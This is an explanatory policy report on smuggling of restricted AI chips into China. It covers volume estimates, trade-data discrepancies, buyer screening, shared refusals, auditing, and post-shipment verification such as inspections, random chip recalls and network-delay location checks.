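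As a rough check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged around 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applying those averages to every listing gives $57 \times 1{,}200 + 75 \times 400 = 98{,}400$ chips. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings may be fake, and the largest deals wouldn't appear on a public marketplace, so the search is better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

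Epoch AI, a research group, extended the estimate through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents (chips weighted by their computing power relative to Nvidia's H100), with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the flow twice, from the chips that leave legitimate supply chains and from those on sale in China, and combined the results.

The first calculation starts with public allegations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case and the Singapore company Megaspeed account for 89% of that. The Megaspeed figure is inferred from chips that are unaccounted for. The company had imported at least 136,000 chips, and Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of some 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them went to China.

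After discounting doubtful allegations, Epoch AI adjusts for smuggling that nobody has detected. If $K$ is the known quantity that really arrived and $d$ is the share of smuggling that comes to light, the total is

$$T=\frac{K}{d}$$

Suppose $K$ is 130,000 H100-equivalents, an invented figure that roughly reproduces Epoch AI's median for this calculation.

| Share detected | Total smuggled |
|---|---|
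| 80% | 162,500 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 10% | 1,300,000 |

Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of 25%. It gives the range as 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew on research into tax evasion, where the detected share is about 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is 33%. It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. That makes sense for a large buyer with years of invoices, but less so for a shell company that places one order and dissolves.

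The calculation from the Chinese market gives a median of about 700,000, against 530,000 for the first calculation. Their agreement is reassuring, but less so than if they were independent, because both rely heavily on investigative journalism and they probably include some of the same chips.

The table compares Epoch AI's figures with CNAS's for 2024 and with estimates by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who built on CNAS's work. The numbers are medians or central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets, as Epoch AI reports them.

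| Period and unit | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Through 2025, H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The difference in the last row is partly due to the mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer and more powerful Blackwell generation.

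Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled computing power would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips abroad that Chinese companies use over a network. The smuggled share of that total would be about 24%. On either figure, smuggling is a substantial source of computing for China. It could be a secondary source or the largest one, depending on where the true amount falls in Epoch AI's range.

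### Comparing two countries' trade records

Economists can look for re-routed goods without starting from known cases. They compare the exporting country's records with the importing country's, since most shipments should appear in both. If the records used to agree but begin to differ just after sanctions take effect, some of the goods may have gone elsewhere.

Suppose country A sells goods to country B and sends them by lorry through country C. A then bans sales of certain goods to C. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

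| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Banned goods: A's recorded exports to B | 10 | 55 |
| Banned goods: B's recorded imports from A | 10 | 35 |
| Other goods: A's recorded exports to B | 20 | 30 |
| Other goods: B's recorded imports from A | 20 | 30 |

A's exports of other goods to B rose by half, perhaps because B's economy was growing. If exports of the banned goods had grown at the same rate, they would have reached $15 million. They reached $55 million, so $40 million is abnormal. B recorded only $35 million in imports, so $20 million, or half of the abnormal trade, disappeared on the way. C is the obvious place to look for it. The other $20 million did reach B, and a rise in B's exports to C would suggest that traders in B sent it on.

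A third comparison guards against another mistake. A's factories might simply have started making more of the banned goods, in which case exports would have risen everywhere. Economists therefore subtract the corresponding change in A's exports to the rest of the world. In logarithms, with $w_1$ for the growth factor of banned goods sold to the rest of the world and $w_2$ for that of other goods, the triple difference is

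$$\left(\ln\frac{55}{10}-\ln\frac{30}{20}\right)-\left(\ln w_1-\ln w_2\right)$$

If sales to the rest of the world did not change, the second bracket is zero and the result is about 1.30. A's exports of banned goods to B were therefore $e^{1.30}$, or about 3.7, times what the comparisons predict.

*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) applied this approach to Russia, using monthly records for thousands of product categories from January 2017 to December 2023. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan share a customs union with Russia, which is a natural transit route for European goods going to them. After the sanctions of 2022, exports from the EU and Britain to the three countries rose sharply, and by an extra 20–45% for sanctioned goods. About half of the abnormal exports never appeared in the destination's import records.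 The missing trade was 30–50% more common in product groups under sanctions.

The timing makes an innocent explanation unlikely. Exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods followed similar trends until March 2022, and the new routes emerged within the next two to four months. In February 2023 the EU restricted the transit through Russia of goods with both civilian and military uses, and the missing trade in those goods then fell somewhat relative to other goods. There was also less re-routing of products that usually depend on trade finance, which suggests that banks' checks had some effect.

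Exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries grew sharply, but the increase, including goods lost in transit, equalled only about 10% of the fall in direct exports to Russia. China and Turkey, which had not imposed sanctions, replaced more of the lost trade with their own exports. For hundreds of products, though, re-routing replaced a large share of the lost trade. The sanctions cut the overall flow heavily, but many Russian buyers who needed a particular part could probably still get it.

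Epoch AI made a similar comparison for chips in a September 2026 analysis, which its *Geopolitics of AI* summarises. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Here the importing country had the higher figure, whereas in the Russian case the exporting countries did. This is consistent with smuggling, because smugglers have to hide the chips from Malaysian officials but have less reason to hide them in China, where selling them is legal.

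Part of a gap like this can have innocent causes. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values usually leave out. A shipment may leave in December and arrive in January, or the two customs offices may classify it differently. China may also count some servers as imports from Malaysia that only passed through a free-trade zone and never entered Malaysia's export figures. Freight and timing can't plausibly explain a sixfold difference, but classification and transit could explain more of it. The category also includes ordinary servers without restricted chips.

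A false label can create the same discrepancy. In October 2026 Malaysian customs seized 30 AI servers, worth $12.2 million, that were declared as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If the servers had left under that label and entered China as servers, they would have added to the discrepancy, but using the same false label in both countries would have avoided this. The method also misses goods that travel by routes whose records nobody has compared.

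Grunewald and Fist cite an order of 2,400 H100 chips for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, a trade gap of $3.2 billion would correspond to 64,000 chips, about 14% of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates for the same two years. Newer chips cost more, which would make the share smaller. Unless Epoch AI's total is too high, the rest must have travelled by other routes or under other labels.

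### Can buyers run smuggled chips at scale?

Nvidia used to say there was "no evidence of chip diversion", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. That claim no longer holds after Hsu's guilty plea. In response to press reports of smuggling in 2025, the company also argued that building data centres from smuggled products was a losing proposition, technically and economically, because data centres need service and support, which it provides only for authorised products.

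This argument has some merit. Training a large AI model can keep thousands of connected chips busy for weeks, and hardware on that scale breaks down regularly. An operator who can't get replacement parts or help from the manufacturer will lose time. But many uses need fewer chips. A company can run a finished model for its customers on a few servers, and if one fails, the others keep working. Grunewald and Fist add that buyers can combine small orders into larger clusters once the chips are in China.

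Prices also suggest that smuggled chips are useful. Grunewald and Fist found that they cost not much more in China than legal chips did in the United States, while Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to 1.5 or 2 times what the server maker charges. Either way, experienced buyers were paying at least the normal price for hardware without a warranty, so they presumably expected it to work.

The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips found in a Shanghai data centre was one it had delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The chips in this rack, a GB300 NVL72, work together as one system, which makes it much harder to install than an ordinary server. Its presence in the data centre doesn't show how well it ran, and one rack is far smaller than a cluster of thousands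 of chips.

Nvidia's argument therefore lowers the estimated usefulness of the smuggled chips but not their number. If they did on average 70% of the work of supported chips (an invented figure), Epoch AI's median of 660,000 would do the work of about 460,000 supported ones. That adjustment is much smaller than the uncertainty about how many chips arrived.

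## How can a disguised order be detected before it ships?

Brook can pick a name that resembles nothing on the government's lists, but to buy servers it also has to give the manufacturer an address, a telephone number and a contact, and it has to pay. Creating new contact details for every attempt takes time and money, so someone running several front companies may reuse a few. The manufacturer can also check whether the order's purpose, size and route make sense for a company like Brook.

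### Details that companies share

Entity resolution means deciding whether records under different names refer to the same person or company. Investigators use similar methods to find separate companies controlled by the same people. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, a 2022 think-tank report, gives the example of a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe that shares a telephone number with a supplier of engines to the Russian military, a link that a search for the number would reveal.

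Suppose that the manufacturer refused two other applicants last year, Reed and Mill, because neither would say who was going to use the servers. Both had sent a deposit, which the manufacturer returned. Its records now look like this:

| Detail | Brook | Reed | Mill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered office | 8 Quay Road | 8 Quay Road | 8 Quay Road |
| Telephone number | Ends in 4471 | Ends in 4471 | Ends in 9020 |
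| Director | J. Marlow | J. Marlow | P. Stone |
| Account that sent the deposit | None yet | Ends in 663 | Ends in 663 |

The address belongs to a corporate service provider with 5,000 clients, in a country with 100,000 companies. About 5% of the companies there would share it with Brook by coincidence. If half of all connected companies share an office, a match is ten times as likely for a connected pair as for an unconnected one. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds:

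$$\text{odds after the match}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{share of connected pairs that match}}{\text{share of unconnected pairs that match}}$$

If one new customer in 1,000 is connected to Reed, the shared office raises the chance that Brook is connected from 0.1% to about 1%. The next table adds the other details, again with invented figures.

| What Brook and Reed share | Connected pairs that match | Unconnected pairs that match | Ratio | Chance of a connection |
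|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered office | 50% | 5% | 10 | 1% |
| Telephone number | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 17% |
| Director | 30% | 0.1% | 300 | 23% |
| All three | 3% | 0.000005% | 600,000 | 99.8% |

None of the three details would be convincing alone. Together they make a coincidence very unlikely if the matches are independent, which is the condition for multiplying the ratios as in the last row. The matches would not be independent if the service provider supplied the same telephone line and nominee director to, say, a tenth of its clients. An unconnected company would then have a 0.5% chance of sharing all three details with Brook. Even if half of all connected companies shared all three, the ratio would be 100 and the chance of a connection about 9%. The manufacturer would need a match that didn't come from the provider, such as a bank account or a web domain.

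Mill and Brook share only an office. But Mill and Reed paid from the same account, so Mill probably belongs to the group if Reed does. Following links from company to company can uncover a whole network, but it can also group unrelated companies, because an accountant's telephone number would connect all of the accountant's clients.

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists several warning signs of a disguised order for AI chips. One is an address that is the same as a listed party's or similar to it. Another is an end user whose premises are a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company. A home address is also a warning sign if the customer wants more chips than a person could use and gives no other location for them, as is a telephone number that doesn't match the customer's country.

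If a customer shares an address with a listed company, BIS requires the exporter to verify that the customer is a different company and doesn't intend to pass the goods on to the listed one. A link to Reed is weaker evidence, since Reed was never on a list and the manufacturer may have misjudged Reed. But it still gives the manufacturer a reason to ask Brook the question that Reed wouldn't answer.

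### Who is behind the buyer

To map a customer's ownership, an exporter looks up the customer's shareholders, then the shareholders of any that are companies, and continues until it reaches people or runs out of records. For AI chips, BIS treats it as a red flag if the customer won't say where its ultimate parent is headquartered or the exporter can't find out, so a gap in the map is a reason to hold the order. The exporter may also find a shareholder on a restricted-party list whose stake is below the 50% threshold of the suspended Affiliates Rule.

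Even specialists can struggle to trace a company's owners. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, used corporate records to investigate the ownership of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation in the United States. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. That would justify close questioning before a sale, but it doesn't establish who controls the company, and a seller would have less time to investigate than C4ADS had.

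### Whether the order fits the buyer

A seller can easily compare a customer's line of business with its order. BIS's guidance on AI chips lists banks, mail centres, freight forwarders and retailers outside electronics as examples of recipients that wouldn't normally need large numbers of the chips. Janford Realtor, the front company in the Tampa case, would have failed this comparison. But Brook can describe itself as a cloud-computing company when it registers, and its order will then fit its stated business.

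The size of the order is harder to explain away. BIS flags customers that received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the United States first restricted exports of them, and customers whose purchases rose sharply afterwards. It also advises exporters to check whether a new customer was incorporated after that date, because the controls may have created the demand for such a company. Four years later, though, the description also fits honest AI companies founded during the boom, so a match justifies questioning a customer but isn't enough to refuse the order.

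Checking the buyer's power supply is a better test, as officials argued about OBON in the Super Micro case. If Brook orders 400 servers that draw 10 kilowatts each, a warehouse with a 500-kilowatt supply could run only 50 of them. If Brook says it has rented space in someone else's data centre, the manufacturer can call the data centre. BIS recommends getting a written statement from the data centre that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. It calls a visit by the supplier or an independent auditor a best practice, and suggests additional scrutiny for sites of 10 megawatts or more, enough for about 1,000 such servers.

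A front company could pass a check of its premises by renting suitable space that it never means to use. The rent would make the scheme more expensive, and the landlord might expose it, but the manufacturer would still have to check after delivery to find out whether the servers stayed there.

### Unusual routes

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its general "Know Your Customer" guidance, lists as warning signs vague delivery dates, out-of-the-way destinations and shipping routes that are abnormal for the product. A related sign, according to the trade law firm ST&R, is a customer who buys "ex works" (collecting the goods at the seller's premises) and arranges all shipping through a freight forwarder. The seller then has little control over where the goods go and may never see the full route.

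A single shipment to Kuala Lumpur for a Malaysian buyer looks normal, so a change in trade routes usually shows only across many shipments. Using Southeast Asian trade data, C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, close to the price of one server in the failed Thai order. C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chips, so the method would miss falsely labeled goods.

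Records of past shipments can't stop a network's first order, but they can help stop the next one if the seller learns of them in time. Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025) reports that Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official, wants the agency to have more information about controlled goods leaving third countries. For Russia, BIS wants exporters and banks to check customers against a list of firms that have shipped high-priority goods there. According to ST&R, these goods fall into 50 customs categories, and exporters should look for red flags before dealing with a company on the list.

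### How good these checks are

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate ten ways of verifying compliance that they think authorities and exporters could introduce within about a year. Three concern the buyer and its stated purpose.

| Check | What it involves | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced KYC checks | The exporter traces owners and directors, often with software that searches corporate records | Medium | The software is only as good as its data, and the check stops at the sale |
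| KYC compliance audits | An accredited auditor reviews whether the exporter did its KYC checks properly | Medium | Exporters may fail to report the customers whose files need an audit |
| End-use and line-of-business cross-checks | An auditor compares the declared use with company records | Low | A front company can have a suitable line of business |

The ratings are based on three kinds of adversary: well-funded state-linked buyers, companies that buy through shell companies, and brokers like Brook. "Medium" means a check gives meaningful assurance, but a sophisticated buyer could get around it. "Low" means a moderately resourced buyer could get around the check alone, although it may still flag problems.

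Avellar and Grunewald state that their ratings reflect their judgement "rather than empirical testing", so nobody can use them to calculate how many front companies a medium-rated check would stop. Their reasons for the ratings are more informative than the ratings themselves.

The medium rating for enhanced KYC may be too high. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve these checks for high-risk cases, which they define by BIS's existing red flags. A front company that raised no red flags would therefore get only the ordinary check, though such customers most need a thorough one. A size threshold would avoid this problem, and they suggest one for the audits. These could cover any customer that buys more than a set number of restricted chips within 12 months. Exporters would upload a report on each such customer to a BIS platform, which would compare the reports with licences and shipping records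 to find missing reports. An exporter could still pass an audit after carefully checking false papers that Brook had supplied.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that several imperfect checks can add up to make evasion harder. That depends on whether the checks use different evidence. Three independent checks that each catch half of all front companies would together catch 87.5%. If all three rely on the same signed statement from Brook, they may catch no more than one would. Checking the data centre's power supply therefore adds more than sending another questionnaire.

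### What other sellers know

In the example, the manufacturer could compare Brook's details with Reed's and Mill's only because all three had approached it. If Reed and Mill had gone to a competitor, it would have had nothing to compare. The refusal also would not have stopped the people behind them. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few large distributors and a much more scattered worldwide network of small resellers, so a refused buyer has many other places to try.

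If each seller independently has an 80% chance of refusing Brook, the chance that at least one of $n$ sellers accepts is $1-0.8^n$, which is 67% for five sellers and 89% for ten. If every seller improved its checks enough to refuse 90% of the time, Brook would still have a 65% chance with ten sellers. If the refusal rate stayed at 80% but all the sellers respected the first refusal, Brook's chance would be 20%. The real gain from sharing refusals would be smaller, because sellers who see the same papers will often make the same decision, but it could still be larger than the gain from somewhat better checks by each seller.

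BIS already passes some warnings between companies. ST&R describes "supplier list letters", which name unlisted foreign companies that have dealt with worrying destinations or users. In a "red flag letter", BIS tells a firm that one of its customers may have illegally passed on the kind of product the customer buys. Under "Project Guardian", BIS asks companies to watch for a particular buyer or product, refuse or suspend any matching order, and call the local enforcement office. This is close to a shared refusal, but it works only if someone has told BIS about the buyer and BIS has written to the next seller the buyer approaches.

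Under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, American banks may exchange information about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism, with legal protection for doing so. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar platform for cloud providers, which rent out computing power. Sellers of servers could use one too, but it would raise several problems.

Competition law is one obstacle to a shared customer database. Because the sellers are rivals, a court might treat an agreement to turn away the same customers as an illegal boycott. The database could also show each firm who was buying from the others. The risk would be lower if entries left out prices and quantities and each seller decided for itself whether to sell, or if BIS ran the database.

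Sharing customer details also raises privacy concerns, because the most useful ones for entity resolution include directors' names, private telephone numbers and bank accounts. European law in particular restricts the sharing of personal data. Sellers could exchange scrambled versions that a recipient can match only to details it already has. This protects long, random identifiers fairly well, but a telephone number is short enough that a recipient could recover it by trying every possibility.

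The most serious objection to binding shared refusals is that they would shut out honest firms. If 10,000 honest companies want servers and each seller mistakenly refuses 1% of applicants, the first seller would refuse 100 of them. Today, those 100 can try a second seller, which would refuse only about one of them if the sellers' mistakes are independent. If the first refusal were shared and binding, all 100 would be shut out. A company could also get a competitor refused by reporting it.

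Sellers could reduce the harm by treating another firm's refusal as a reason to investigate rather than proof of wrongdoing, and by deleting old entries. Blocked firms should also be able to find out why they were blocked and respond. But an explanation that helps an honest company correct a mistake would also show Brook what to change. A neutral reviewer could hear the company's side without revealing every detail that raised suspicion, though someone would have to pay for the review.

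### Private auditors

Accredited auditors could do some of this work. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes requiring importers of certain goods to hire a BIS-approved audit firm. The auditors would mainly inspect goods after delivery, at an estimated cost of $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about 0.005% of the purchase price. BIS would need the equivalent of 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the programme. These figures cover only inspections, and reviewing KYC files would cost extra.

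The Super Micro case is the best argument for having outsiders check orders before shipment, because an external auditor wouldn't have worked for the executives accused of steering the orders through. But an auditor that blocks many sales may lose clients to a more lenient competitor. Under Grunewald's proposal, BIS would approve each audit plan and could penalise a firm that didn't carry it out. That should discourage auditors from skipping steps, though it is harder to punish one that completes every step without looking closely.

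### BIS's own data and staff

BIS is best placed to connect Reed, Mill and Brook across different sellers, because it receives licence applications and can see export filings from the whole country. But it rarely checks a buyer on site before the goods leave. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, of which 54 (3%) took place before shipment.

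CSIS reported in 2022 that BIS's main trade databases crashed routinely and that analysts worked mostly with Google searches and Excel. Former officials told CSIS that the Russian or Chinese military could sometimes set up a shell company in days, while BIS might need years to uncover it. CSIS proposed spending about $25 million a year for five years on better systems. Based on similar projects at other agencies, it estimated that relatively modest investments could make analysts 5 to 10 times as productive.

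Senator Jim Banks (2026), in *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement*, calls BIS's systems "antiquated" and urges it to buy commercial tools that map corporate relationships and flag anomalies. He cites the case of Huawei, a Chinese company on the BIS Entity List that reportedly obtained millions of chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through Sophgo, another firm. A company that takes chips apart for analysis discovered this and told TSMC, which told BIS. Better software might not have helped if nobody had given BIS the information. Similarly, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, attributes the lack of routine cooperation between BIS and the intelligence agencies more to policy trade-offs than to technical limits.

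BIS has more money than it used to. Its enforcement unit received $87 million in fiscal 2025, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), testimony in which the head of enforcement lists advanced analytics among his priorities. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, put the fiscal 2026 figure at $122 million in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) and asked Congress for $301 million for fiscal 2027, which would raise enforcement positions from 299 to 669. The administration requested $450 million for the whole agency, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, would provide $414.2 million.

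BIS needs staff as much as software. Kessler says his agents already have more cases and leads than they can handle, and a program that links thousands of companies would produce many more. CSIS foresaw this and proposed 48 additional enforcement positions alongside the new technology. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* criticises the 2027 request because BIS's statement doesn't mention building up guidance and outreach for exporters, who carry out most of the checks before anything ships.

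## Can anyone check where the goods went afterwards?

Once the servers have arrived, someone can check whether Brook kept its promise to use them itself. If 400 servers should be running in a hall near Kuala Lumpur and only 50 are there, a count would reveal the shortfall, however good Brook's papers were.

BIS already carries out nearly all of its end-use checks after shipment, but they are few and have to cover every kind of product it controls. For AI chips it has "no reliable way" to know where they end up, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

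Avellar and Grunewald compare several ways to check where the goods went. The ratings in the table are again their own judgement, and the accredited auditors don't exist yet.

| Method | Who would do it | Main cost | Main weakness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | BIS, the exporter or an accredited auditor | Staff time, some of which software could save | Forged papers, and resellers whose records are out of reach | Low |
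| On-site inspection | BIS or an accredited auditor | Travel and skilled labour | Staged equipment | High |
| Remote video | BIS or an accredited auditor | Cameras, or staff time at the data centre | Staged or synthetic video | Medium |
| Random return requests | BIS or an auditor picks the chips, the owner ships them, and US posts abroad examine them | Secure storage and trained staff at those posts | Needs a registry of who owns which chip | High |
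| Signal delay | The chipmaker builds the system; exporters or end users run the check | Under $1 million for chip software, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | No information until the chips are online | High |

### Following the papers

An auditor traces a chip by comparing the licence, invoice and end-use statement with the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's records. Several firms produce these documents, so a false statement in one has to match the others to go unnoticed. If Brook's invoice lists 400 servers and the warehouse logged 300, somebody has to explain the difference.

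Chips become hard to trace once a foreign reseller owns them. American export law still applies to the reseller, but an auditor would need access to its records and perhaps help from its government. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use tracing mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to barred customers. That check would have done little about the servers in the Greg Lui case, whose packing list was accurate as far as Kuala Lumpur.

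### Looking at the servers

Before an on-site inspection, the company sends the inspectors a floor plan, a list of serial numbers and the names of the staff who will show them round. The inspectors then count the chips and read the serial numbers on a random sample. They also need an independent record of what should be there, but BIS's record is incomplete. Licence applications and export filings show how many chips a customer has received over time, but most customers don't have to keep an inventory for BIS. Data centres in a special authorisation programme do, and they report to BIS twice a year. Even without a complete record, an inspector may notice that a building is far too small for the chips its owner has bought.

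Because the Super Micro defendants allegedly got replica servers past an audit, Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to confirm that the equipment works, examine the labels for tampering, and check the identities of the company's representatives. The best test is to switch a chip on and verify its identity cryptographically, which can't be faked by copying a label. This takes longer, so they suggest reading serial numbers first and then confirming with the cryptographic test.

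Video inspection is cheaper than a site visit because nobody has to travel. Fixed cameras can watch the servers continuously, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) watches nuclear material. Each camera signs its footage with a digital certificate and is in view of another camera, which would record any tampering. Where fixed cameras aren't practical, an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor makes unpredictable requests, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. These requests are meant to expose AI-generated video, but they may work less well as video generation improves. They also don't help detect fake servers in real footage.

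Avellar and Grunewald warn against relying on inspections alone, citing the IAEA's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s. The agency's inspectors had concentrated on facilities and material Iraq declared. Chip inspectors have an easier job in one respect. They can catch Brook without finding Lantern's secret data centre, because the servers' absence from Brook's building is already evidence.

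### Calling chips back at random

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS ask owners to send in some of their chips instead of visiting them. BIS would keep a registry of serial numbers and owners and choose chips from it at random. The owner of each chosen chip would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it, by an established courier, to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. The deadline is short so that any chip arriving in time was probably already in the country when BIS requested it. Staff would check the chip and send it back.

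Suppose that Brook has diverted a share $p$ of its chips and BIS calls $n$ of them. Each call has a chance of $1-p$ of picking a chip that Brook still has, so the chance of picking at least one missing chip is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 5% of the chips are gone and BIS calls 60, this is $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95%.

| Share diverted | Chance of calling a missing chip with 60 requests | Requests needed for a 95% chance |
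|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 14 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 |

The number of chips the customer owns hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. If each of Brook's 400 servers held eight chips, Brook would have 3,200, and sixty requests would be about as informative as they would be for a customer with 100,000. If Brook has passed everything to Lantern, a single request is enough.

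However, all 60 requests have to go to the same customer. If BIS drew 60 chips at random from a registry of a million, it would have only a 17% chance of picking any of Brook's 3,200. It would do better to choose customers by risk first and then sample each one's chips.

A missing chip also isn't proof of diversion. If 1% of honest customers' parcels arrive late or get lost, an honest customer that receives 60 requests has a 45% chance of at least one failure. Avellar and Grunewald would treat a failure as a reason to investigate or inspect, which seems right.

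They expect the burden on owners to be small because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. But at that rate a customer of Brook's size would replace only 14 chips a year, and 60 requests would be more than four times that number. For a customer with 100,000 chips, 60 requests would add 13% to the usual replacements. At the price in Alan Hao Hsu's largest order, 60 chips would be worth about $1.4 million. BIS could lend spare chips while the originals were away, but removing one from a rack of 72 that work as a single system could still interrupt a lot of computing.

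The registry is probably the hardest part because it would be incomplete without records of resales abroad, which depend on foreign companies and governments. Some governments may want to help. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which would also limit the number of embassies that need secure storage and trained staff. They class the method as novel, so its high rating is not based on past use.

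### Measuring distance by delay

A chip that is online can be checked without anybody handling it. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a short message (a ping) and times the reply. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go out and back. If the round trip takes $t$ milliseconds, the chip's greatest possible distance in kilometres is

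$$d_{\max}=200\times\frac{t}{2}=100t$$

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cable detours, router delays and the chip's own response time all slow the reply. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip could be no more than 1,500 km away.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore, about 300 km from Brook's data centre near Kuala Lumpur. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need almost 20 milliseconds to answer over fibre. A reply in 10 milliseconds would therefore rule out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. A reply in 40 milliseconds would allow any distance up to 4,000 km, which includes much of China but also the whole of Malaysia, so it wouldn't show that the chip had left Brook's data centre.

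Landmarks have to be close to the chips they check, especially near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a landmark server there would need a reply within one or two milliseconds to rule out a chip in China, and ordinary network delays could make an honest data centre fail. With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests checking the result against internet providers' data on how their networks connect. The brief *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which draws on interviews with seven academics, puts the median error below 100 km. That is easily precise enough for Kuala Lumpur, but half of the errors would be larger, which could matter in Hanoi.

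The chip also has to prove its identity, because otherwise any computer near the landmark could answer for a chip in Shanghai. Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key. The landmark sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the landmark verifies the signature. The number is new each time, so an old answer can't be reused. The proof is reliable only if the key is well protected, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that better physical protection would make location checks much more trustworthy. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores recognising a chip by characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key.

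Researchers expect attempts to falsify the measurement, although the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* points out that a large data centre would have to falsify it for many thousands of chips.

The method can't locate a chip during shipping or storage, because the chip has no power or network connection and can't respond. Brook could hand over the servers before ever plugging them in, and the landmark would receive no reply, just as it would if an honest customer's building were late. A deadline for the first reply would help. If none of Brook's 3,200 chips had responded six months after delivery, BIS would have good reason to send an inspector. Some honest data centres deliberately stay off the internet and would need inspections in any case.

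### Nvidia's software

Delay checks have worked in a demonstration. Avellar and Grunewald describe a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia had privately shown its own version, optional software that estimated a chip's location from communication delays to servers run by Nvidia.

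The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), customers install an open-source program that reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The product supports three generations of chips but can verify the identity of only the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. H100s, which appear in several of the smuggling cases, belong to the oldest generation.

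On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia said that its staff would keep checking equipment at customers' sites and that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2025 alone is more than twice that number. Most of the customers whose chips are covered chose to install the software, and a customer planning to divert its chips would be unlikely to volunteer.

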